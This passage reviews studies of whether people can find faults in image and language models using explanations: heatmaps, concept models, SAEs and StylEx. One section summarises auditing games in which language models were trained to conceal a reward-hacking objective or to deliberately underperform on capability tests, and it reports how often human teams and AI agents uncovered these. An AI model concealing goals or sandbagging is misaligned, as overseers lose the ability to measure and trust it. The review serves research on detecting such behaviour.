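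| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues say this success is limited to visible cues. The medians don't distinguish between the cues, so the evidence about blur comes mainly from the computer tests.

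Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, and the researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective. The explanations did have some effect, though. People who saw only the answers gave both models a 4, while those with heatmaps or TCAV gave the faulty one a 3, a statistically significant difference. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, these people had become hesitant but had not found the fault.

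A low rating doesn't show that a participant identified the fault, since somebody could mark a model down for a reason unrelated to the cue. Participants gave reasons for their decisions, but the main results are the ratings. The warning alone didn't help. Among people who received it but saw no explanation, the faulty model got a higher median rating than the sound one.

### A concept nobody has proposed

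TCAV tests only the concepts a user proposes, so the user needs some warning of what the fault might be. A user has no reason to collect example pictures of hospital tags unless they already suspect that tags matter. They also have to test the concept against the right class, because the researchers planted each cue in only one class.

Testing many concepts works poorly as a substitute for suspecting a particular one. Suppose a user tests 50 concepts on each of the ten dog breeds. At a significance level of 0.05, about 25 of the 500 tests would be positive even if none of the concepts mattered. A stricter threshold would remove most of these false positives, but it wouldn't help if "tag" was not among the 50 concepts.

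Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, an early method that cuts pictures into patches and finds concepts automatically. Its first step isolated the tag as a separate patch in only 25% of the examples they tried, and was ineffective for stripes and blur. If ACE never isolates the tag, the user has no "tag" concept to inspect.

### What a trained classifier can detect

People may have missed the faults because the explanations contained no trace of them, or only traces too subtle to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to recognise faulty models from their explanations, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining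 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy; random guessing would give 50%.

They also object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures use different units for each kind of explanation and are hard to interpret. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for a known cue, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images normally score well below 0.1, so the size of this problem must depend on how the images are made. The objection doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

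The table gives the classifier's accuracy for two collections of shapes. The concept method, Concept Model Extraction, predicts concept values from a model's activations.

| Shapes and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
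| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The explanations contained traces of the fault. On 3dshapes, the classifier could recognise a faulty model almost perfectly from heatmaps of pictures that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use.

Concepts did worst in five of the six tests and slightly better than heatmaps in the sixth. For pictures without the cue, the classifier's accuracy with concepts was only 53–65%. One reason may be that a short list of concept values can hold fewer subtle traces than a heatmap with thousands of pixels. The researchers' account of the results also suggests that the cue was one of the extracted concepts, in which case the scores were this modest even with the cue on the list.

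The finding is of little direct use to someone with one suspicious model. The classifier learned from 140 models whose condition was already known, and they all had either the same cue or none. It labels a model "faulty" or "sound" without naming the cue. A harder test would be to train it on models with a stripe and try it on models with a square. If it still worked, people could use it more generally to learn whether a model was worth searching for a fault.

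### Describing where a model fails

People can do better when the task gives them a starting point. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe groups of 20 pictures on which an object detector had failed. The model's mistakes, which nobody had planted, were outlined in red. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, a similar clustering method, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes.

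Each student wrote 12 hypotheses, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected new pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. They found enough matching pictures for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

With random mistakes, 35% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. This is good evidence that sorting a model's errors can help people find a real weakness, at least when they have some training in machine learning.

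The same study gives a strong reason to check any such hypothesis on new pictures. A student's hypothesis was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the pictures in the slice. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two clustering methods. Johnson and colleagues think the clustering picks out unrepresentative failures. For example, a slice could consist entirely of missed trains in snow even if the model detects most trains in snow.

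Three students described each slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Even a correct description identifies only where the model fails and doesn't explain why. CB-SLICE adds concept keywords meant to help with the cause, and the same kind of study could show whether those keywords improve people's hypotheses or just make people more confident in them.

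### A background that never changes

Concept explanations can also fail when the evidence is clearly visible. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 novices pictures of people near railway tracks and a simulated AI's judgement of whether each situation was dangerous. Five other pictures served as the explanation. Participants learned that these pictures activated the AI in a similar way, so the AI had used anything they all had in common.

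In some trials, all five pictures had the same background as the original. This should count against the AI, because the background had nothing to do with the danger. A training video had warned participants that explanation pictures can be too similar, and that an AI with such explanations might fail on new pictures.

Participants nevertheless gave an average rating of 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 were indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and five preferred it to vary. When the person's distance from the tracks varied, which suggested that the AI was ignoring the most relevant feature, participants preferred a constant background. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether a feature matters for danger, rather than whether the AI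 was using it, and so paid no attention to the background.

Participants in this study rated how well the AI had done its job rather than searching for a fault, and railway safety experts might have reacted differently. But the repetition was much more obvious than it would be in practice, where the pictures might share only a rural setting or sunny weather. Müller and Klausing point out that earlier studies with more favourable results mostly used cues that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark. With a repeated background, users have to compare several pictures and then realise that the similarity is a bad sign.

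### Expert teams and concealed behaviour

Researchers who study language models have given experts much more time and many more tools. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found it.

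Three of the four teams succeeded, a better result than Adebayo and colleagues' participants achieved without a warning, but this is weak evidence about SAEs alone. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes such audits as drawing on behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools, so a team that succeeds with several of these may not have needed the SAE. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate, since this result is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

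*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a second game, in which a team of three or four people examined five language models. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that could raise suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

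The team's tools included linear probes for deception, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, like those that produce CAVs. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. Unlike the people in the dog-breed study, who lacked the right concept, the team had a concept close to the fault, but a high score could also mean something else.

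Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were faulty. They describe the results as promising but found no strong evidence that SAEs would have let the team win. Knowing the answer makes it much easier to pick the relevant feature out of a long list.

A fair test of SAEs would give similar teams the same models and let only half the teams use an SAE. If SAEs raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 58 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 160 person-hours per team, the test would take more than 18,000 hours of expert work. People who have learned a model's hidden fault also can't be tested on that model again.

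### Automated investigators

To avoid these costs, Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents in place of people. Their benchmark has 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of version and tool set.

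With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies, and they raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of these tools used the model's latent space. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help with one behaviour. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs with the best prompting tools.

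In another case, the agent failed to follow up a useful clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The clue was an active feature whose description concerned the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence for a known hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right hypothesis.

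An experienced person might have made the connection, so we can't assume people would succeed at the same rates. The agent's ability may also have limited the results, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to use their tools better. The SAE tool returned only a fixed list of features active on 50 prepared prompts, and the agent couldn't search the dictionary or see how features responded to its own questions. The SAE came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no feature for something that later training added.

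The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how easy such models are to interpret. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with ones that arise naturally.

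### Minutes, days and the choice of vocabulary

More time and expertise did not reliably lead to better results. The experts in the sandbagging game each spent at least 40 hours on its first phase, while Johnson and colleagues' students spent less than an hour and often found a real weakness. But the students had an easier job, because the researchers had marked the model's errors for them. In the auditing games, the searchers also have to decide which answers are suspicious, and the other side has tried to make that difficult.

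*DEXTER* (2025) describes a study in which 100 crowd workers took about ten minutes each. Part of their task was to rate how well a set of written reports reflected the presence or absence of a planted gender bias. The workers were told which fault to consider, so the study can't show whether they would have found the bias themselves.

Wu and Che argue that searching an ordinary SAE for suspicious features is hard because there is no baseline for which features are unusual in a language model. They instead describe a model using features shared by several other models, then train a separate SAE on what those features leave unexplained. To test this, they planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs with the separate SAE, across two models, but did not rank first with an ordinary SAE on the one model where they compared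 the two methods. The study had no human participants, but a user would have a much shorter list to read.

Sorting features by error, as SAEfarer does, is another way to shorten the list. Kerrigan and colleagues tried it without a planted fault. Models with a certified fault would allow a stricter test, in which people receive the sorted features without a warning and have to name the cue. But sorting by error won't bring a tag to the top if every pre-puberty x-ray in the test set has the tag and no other x-ray does, because the model's reliance on it then causes no errors.

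## Studies in which people decide with a concept model's help

Most people who work with a model have to decide whether to accept its answer about a single case, such as an email or an x-ray. Concepts could help with that decision without revealing any systematic fault. For example, a person who sees that the model has missed the stripes on a bird's chest has a reason to doubt its answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts help people decide, in two experiments with 705 people.

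### Emails and sparrows

In one experiment, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, they sorted photographs of two similar species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but they may disagree about whether it has an "operational tone". Anyone can look for a striped chest on a sparrow, though few people know the two species.

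Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of help, which the researchers assigned at random:

- no help
- the label predicted by a CBM
- the label and the model's six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not
- the same display with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see whether the label changed

Three of the six concepts, such as "time pressure", pointed to fraud, and the other three, such as "reply request", pointed to a legitimate email. Bogani and colleagues chose the ten items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two, one from each class. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

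| Help | Correct, emails | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and clickable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help were better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. But they were only three or four points ahead of the label-only group, a gap that chance could explain, so the result doesn't show that concepts are better than a label alone.

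### Rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones

There were only two possible answers, so people's accuracy on the items the model got wrong measures how often they rejected its answer.

For emails, people who saw only the label resisted 55% of the errors, and people who also saw the concepts resisted significantly more, 68%. But the unaided group did about as well on the same emails as the group that saw concepts. The concepts may mainly have kept people from being misled by a wrong label, rather than helping them notice errors they would otherwise have missed. Puzzlingly, the group with clickable boxes saw the same concepts but did not resist significantly more errors than the label-only group.

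The bird results suggest something different. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from each group's overall accuracy and its accuracy when the model was right.

| Help with birds | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 70% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and clickable concepts | 89% | 60% |

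Here the concepts seem to have helped people accept right answers. None of the differences in the last column was significant, but all three groups with a label did worse there than the group without one. A person who knows little about sparrows may find a wrong label more convincing when it comes with a list of plausible features.

The benefit of noticing more errors also depends on how often the model is wrong. The 13-point advantage on wrongly classified emails adds about 2.6 points to overall accuracy when the model is wrong 20% of the time. On the full set of test emails, the model was wrong only 7.7% of the time, so the same advantage would add one point. Someone who accepted every label would have been right on about 92% of those emails.

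### What people corrected

People who could change a model's concepts by clicking boxes usually left them alone, but they were much more likely to change a concept the model had got wrong. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for birds. This is good evidence that ordinary users can spot a specific mistake inside a model when the concept is something they can see.

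Even so, they left two thirds of the wrong bird concepts unchanged. With emails, many of the changes probably replaced a correct value. If one of an email's six concepts is wrong, these rates imply an average of 0.22 changes to the wrong concept and 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 changes to the other five. Not all of these were mistakes, since the instructions invited people to explore how the label would change. Some probably reflected differences of opinion, since two of the researchers who labelled the concepts independently agreed on 90% of values for birds but only 74% for emails.

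In the bird task, the label predictor classified all 59 test photographs of the two species correctly when given the recorded concept values, so a simulated user who corrected every concept would have repaired every error. The real users chose the right species for only 60% of the model's errors. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, states that such simulations assume somebody already knows which concept predictions are wrong.

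The display also made the users' job harder. They saw which concepts the model had detected, but not the scores or weights, so they could not trace an answer step by step, as was possible in the earlier example of the landbird by the lake. Bogani and colleagues had to warn them that the same set of blue boxes could lead to different labels. A click replaced the model's score with full presence or full absence, but users could not confirm a concept that the model had detected only weakly.

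Some of the boxes may have been misleading. The bird encoder had learned CUB's labels for "brown crown" and "buff nape", which the researchers renamed "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". But the crown is the top of the head, which can be brown on a bird without a crest, and the nape is the back of the neck, not the area above the eye. In the email model, the encoder detected only 7% of the messages labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment, so that box was nearly always grey.

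### The people who never clicked

About a third of the people who could click the boxes never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the bird task). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the group's accuracy in the bird task rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Excluding them made no significant difference in the email task.

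The bird result is the main evidence that clicking helps, and it is weak. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but excluding people who ignored the boxes may have left a more careful or more interested group. The label-only group still included its less careful members, because nobody could tell which of them would have ignored the boxes. Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the gain, but doubt that it explains all of it, since the same exclusion made little difference for emails. However, care may matter more when people have to compare unfamiliar birds feature by feature.

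A fairer estimate compares people by the group researchers assigned them to, whether or not they clicked. With birds, people with clickable boxes scored 83% and people with fixed boxes scored 82%. If having the option to click made no difference to people who never used it, the one-point gap came from the 65% who did, and their gain was about 1.5 points. That is too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size.

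Accuracy was also higher on bird photographs for which people changed at least one concept (88%) than on the others (79%). However, people may have changed concepts when they could see the features clearly, and those photographs would have been easier anyway. With emails, accuracy was 82% when people changed at least one concept and 83% when they didn't.

After the exclusion, accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on items the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on items it got right. Bogani and colleagues write that the improvement came mainly from better resistance to the model's errors. But the model was wrong on only a fifth of the items, so those items added 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to overall accuracy, while the items it got right added 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The only significant advantage over the label-only group was also on items the model got right.

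In the bird task, the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they had recruited, mostly for failing an attention check. Of the 196 who failed one, 130 were in the unaided group and only nine had clickable boxes. This probably left unusually attentive people in the unaided group, which would make the help look less useful than it was.

### A small loss of trust

After the task, people who had received any kind of help rated eight statements about their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. The groups did not differ significantly on any statement or on the average. However, people who had clicked at least once agreed less than the label-only group that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". Their median rating was 3.5, compared with 4 in the label-only group, for emails, and 4, compared with 5, for birds.

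The difference appeared on only one of eight statements, and only after an exclusion. But it was the same statement in both experiments, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Clicking may have drawn people's attention to wrong concepts, or people who already doubted the system may have clicked more. Lower trust is also not necessarily a bad outcome when the model is wrong on about one item in five.

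In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues looked at how people responded to wrong concepts when the model had classified the bird correctly. With fixed boxes, each wrong concept multiplied the odds that people would accept the correct label by 0.72. With clickable boxes, there was no such decline. The difference between the two groups was just significant, although neither trend was significant by itself. If the effect is real, noticing a wrong concept may lead people to reject a correct label, and letting them correct the concept may prevent this.

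### Blackjack and skin images

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had already studied real corrections on a smaller scale. They recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play Blackjack with advice from a CBM. The model predicted concepts from the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. The researchers judged each move against a published strategy guide, not by whether the player won.

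One of the two models recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. The other, which had learned aces and sevens from cards with a different design, did so only 81.3% of the time. Its concept accuracy was still 96.4%, which shows that misreading a few cards can make recommendations much worse. For each model, one group of 13 people saw only the recommended move, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had sliders and heatmaps.

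Seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one, and the combined effect was significant in a one-tailed test. Changing the concepts made no significant difference. Of the 52 people who had sliders to change them, 23 used the sliders, and those 23 were not significantly more accurate than the people who didn't.

Furby and colleagues also measured how often players chose the move that the model recommended, which they call alignment and treat as a sign of trust. Alignment was 86.7% for the 60 moves on which players had used a slider and 77.1% for the rest. The researchers conclude that corrections bring people and model into closer agreement, but the increase may come from how they counted agreement. A move counted if it matched the original recommendation or any that the model gave after a player moved a slider,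 so players who used the sliders had more chances to match. On those 60 moves, players agreed with the original recommendation 76.7% of the time, almost the same as on the rest. A player can also adjust the concepts until the model recommends the move he already had in mind, and such a match isn't evidence that he trusts the model.

In a second study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All the experts had sliders. The seven who used them were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five were right 78.0% of the time.

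The experts agreed with the model's original answer on 81.8% of the images where they didn't use the sliders and 65.6% of the 32 images where they did. Because 65.6% is close to the model's actual accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues suggest that corrections helped the experts trust the model to the right degree. It seems at least as likely that the experts used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

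People can also agree with a model at the right rate but on the wrong cases. If a model is right about seven of ten images, a doctor who agrees with it on exactly those seven gets all ten right. A doctor who agrees with the three wrong answers and four of the right ones also agrees seven times, but gets only four images right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. To measure either for an individual, researchers have to record the person's answer before they show the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, because someone who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer independently. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues recorded this first answer, though Bogani and colleagues' unaided group shows what people would have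 answered on average.

In both of Furby and colleagues' studies, people's corrections affected the model less than simulations would suggest. Their changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers improved only for the worse Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think this is because people and models give the same concepts different importance. Another reason may be that many of the changes were not meant as corrections. They classified 160 of the 243 slider changes in Blackjack as adjustments, such as moving a slider to the middle or changing the same concept more than once. These may have been attempts to see how the model reacted.

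The samples were too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 12 experts and ten images each, the study could have missed an improvement of several points. No experts worked without sliders, so the study can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the corrections. For the Blackjack players, the only comparison without the model was their first game. Bogani and colleagues also object to the sliders because it is unclear what setting a yes-or-no concept to 0.5 means.

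Larger studies with dermatologists have compared AI advice with and without explanations, but the doctors could not correct the concepts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations based on the features dermatologists look for made 116 participants more confident but no more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, such explanations improved the accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points, or about half an image out of the 16 that each doctor diagnosed. Evidence from other fields of medicine is thinner. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found only six studies of concept-based explanations with clinicians, and the largest it describes had 46 participants.

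### How many concepts a person can check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to keep the task manageable, partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 crowd workers tried to predict the answers of a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms. Each worker looked at ten pictures and ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The page used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. A comparison group received no concepts and guessed the network's answer from example pictures of each scene.

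| Explanation | Median time per picture | Visible concepts that people ticked | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists of concepts, people spent more time on each picture but missed more of the concepts in it. Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen pictures for which the recorded concept values always led to the network's answer, so ticking the concepts perfectly would have given 100% in the last column. Even with the shortest list, people's mistakes lowered that figure by more than a third. People did barely better with concepts than with example pictures, which took less time.

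Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on people's preferences. When people had to weigh a simple explanation against a more accurate one, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Predictions were about equally good with 8 and 32 concepts, so the limit doesn't mark a point where performance collapses. The usual CBM for CUB has 112 attributes, and checking them all at the 32-concept group's pace would take more than two and a half minutes per picture.

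Another difficulty, besides the number of concepts, is that a network may be worse at recognising the concepts than the classes they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a standard network's activations to detect the CUB attributes. On a measure that adjusts for how common each attribute or species is, the median attribute scored 2.3% and the median species 65.9%. In their scene data, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". The network may therefore have recognised the room in some other way, even if an explanation based on those objects sounds natural.

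### People who are unsure

A user who checks a concept may also be unsure of the answer, because the wing is behind a branch or its colour is somewhere between grey and brown. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 crowd workers to each label two bird photographs for all 28 groups of CUB attributes. The workers could spread their confidence over several options, such as 70% for a dagger-shaped bill and 30% for a pointed one. About half of the photographs were ones that several models had got wrong.

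Most of the workers were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave zero probability to many rare options, such as purple feathers. A few were badly calibrated. On average, workers set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, perhaps because it is easier to drop an unlikely option or round up to 100% than to adjust every bar. Some were overconfident about body parts that the photograph didn't show.

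Collins and colleagues treated the average labels for each species as correct, so some of these apparent errors, like "brown" for the young gull in the earlier example, may not be mistakes. But they did find real mistakes when they checked the labels by hand.

The researchers then fed the workers' answers into concept embedding models, a type of CBM that represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number. Some of the workers' answers corrected the model's prediction, but others made a correct prediction wrong. Training the model on uncertain labels helped but didn't solve the problem. Because this step was a simulation, in which the workers never saw the model's answers and couldn't choose which concepts to correct, the results don't show how they would have behaved when working with a model.

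How a system interprets a person's doubt can also affect its accuracy. CUB's original labellers could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When Collins and colleagues varied the probability assigned to "probably", the corrected model's accuracy sometimes changed greatly. A doctor who says a lesion is "probably" irregular could therefore help or harm the diagnosis, depending on the probability a programmer assigned to that word.

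Bogani and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird and letting people mark a concept only as present or absent. This made the experiment easier to interpret, but users in practice will often need a third option for "can't tell".

### From one wrong answer to a pattern

These experiments are a good test of whether people notice a single wrong answer, because the researchers know the right answer, everyone sees similar items, and random assignment separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of the label. The experiments are much less informative about whether people can find a systematic fault, which requires comparing several errors.

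Bogani and colleagues' participants had almost no opportunity to do that. Each person saw two errors, one in each direction, and didn't learn that they were errors. All the errors in the bird task came from four photographs. Even a participant who classified all ten birds correctly might not have known what was wrong with the model.

The design also removed the kinds of fault that are hardest to find. Bogani and colleagues deleted the senders' addresses from the emails because a suspicious address would have helped people but wasn't among the model's concepts. In practice, a user might discover that a concept is missing by noticing an obviously fake address that the concepts on the screen don't cover. The bird model had no missing concept or bad rule, since the recorded concept values always led to the right species.

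Ordinary use gives people more examples, but examples of the same kind of error may be far apart. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of its pictures, and a fifth of those errors have the same cause. A user would see one such error in every 50 pictures on average, so seeing three would take about 150 pictures, and by then the user might have forgotten the first.

Combining many users' corrections could shorten the wait. If 86 people keep switching off "crested head" on the same kind of photograph, their clicks form a pattern that none of them could see alone. An analyst could look for such patterns in data like Bogani and colleagues' without running a new experiment. However, the analyst would mostly find concepts that the encoder misdetects, rather than a bad rule like the one that misclassified the landbird by the lake.

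To test directly whether concepts help people diagnose a model's errors, researchers would show participants 40 answers from a model with a planted fault, including perhaps ten errors with the same cause, and give them the right label after each answer. Half the participants would see the concepts, and the other half would see only the model's labels. Everyone would then describe when the model fails, and the researchers would check each description on new pictures, as Johnson and colleagues did with their students' hypotheses.

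## Reports from models in practical use

Specialists who examine models made for real tasks can find real faults, but they can't count the ones they missed. Readers seldom learn how many of the method's leads revealed no fault, or whether a simpler check would have found the same faults. Many of the models in these reports are prototypes or research models, so the term "practical use" applies only loosely.

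### A search tool for pathologists

Pathologists who are unsure how severe a prostate cancer is often look for similar images from earlier patients. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a prototype that finds such images with a neural network. The network turns each tissue image into a list of 128 numbers, and SMILY returns the images whose numbers are closest to those of the user's image. The results can be wrong because two images may look alike for a reason that has no bearing on the diagnosis, and an accuracy score would not reveal this kind of error.

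Users could crop the image to the region that mattered, pick good results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands", which used a CAV. At +0.5, SMILY added half the vector to the numbers representing the user's image and searched again. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from the slider rated the presence of the wanted concept at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. But when another pathologist described the "fused glands" results without being told the concept's name, the description included three other concepts.

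Twelve pathologists then each examined six difficult prostate images, using SMILY for half of the images and an ordinary list of results for the other half. They found SMILY more useful (4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with SMILY, though Cai and colleagues note that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial.

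The pathologists also used the tools for something close to diagnosing the model. When the search kept returning a condition they had not considered, they wondered whether they had missed something or the algorithm had gone wrong. To find out, they removed the feature they suspected, for example by cropping out a gland, and searched again. This small experiment on the network requires no knowledge of how the network works. Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since a user can keep refining the search until the results support the diagnosis they already had in mind. The refinements also changed only the search, not the network, so the next user could run into the same problem.

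### StylEx and the expert panel

StylEx, a method from 2021, looks for visual changes that affect a classifier and leaves people to name them, whereas a slider needs a concept that somebody has already named. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight medical tasks in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, using retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs and chest x-rays.

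StylEx trains an image generator with guidance from the classifier. An encoder turns each picture into latent coordinates, and the generator redraws the picture from them. Training rewards the generator when the copy looks like the original and when the classifier responds to both in the same way. The generator therefore has to preserve details that affect the classifier's output, even if a person would overlook them.

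StylEx then changes one coordinate at a time, redraws the picture and records how the classifier's output changes. Suppose the classifier gives an eye photograph a 0.30 probability of low haemoglobin. Raising one coordinate produces the same eye with thicker eyeliner, and the probability rises to 0.50. This increase of 0.20 exceeds the 0.15 threshold that Lang and colleagues set, so the coordinate passes for this picture. They kept the coordinates that passed for the largest share of pictures and discarded those that raised the output for some pictures and lowered it for others.

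A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists looked at the redrawn pictures. The specialists described what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why the classifier might respond to those changes.

Thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. It also went with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female, which supports the panel's view that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of the patient's demographic group. People listing concepts for eye disease would be unlikely to include eyeliner.

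The exposure of a chest x-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. The panel suggested that hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and that exposure varies more in images from these machines. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The results section links "abnormal" to darker, overexposed images, while the abstract links it to underexposure.

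StylEx changes an image and measures the classifier's response, so it gives good evidence that the classifier reacts to something in the change. The panel's explanations for these reactions are less certain. A pale ring around the cornea and higher blood sugar both usually come with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the sickest patients had already left the screening programme that supplied the photographs. In a model that predicts race from chest x-rays, collarbone position also had the opposite effect to the one the panel expected, and the panel again suggested that a quirk of the data might be the cause. Either explanation may be right, but if a panel can explain an effect in both directions, its explanation needs a separate test.

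Lang and colleagues compared the findings with the medical literature and present them as hypotheses. They suggest fixes, such as training separate models for bedside and standard x-rays or photographing patients without makeup, but did not try them. They also mention attributes that the experts could not describe or explain. They do not say how many there were, so readers cannot tell how often StylEx gives a useful lead.

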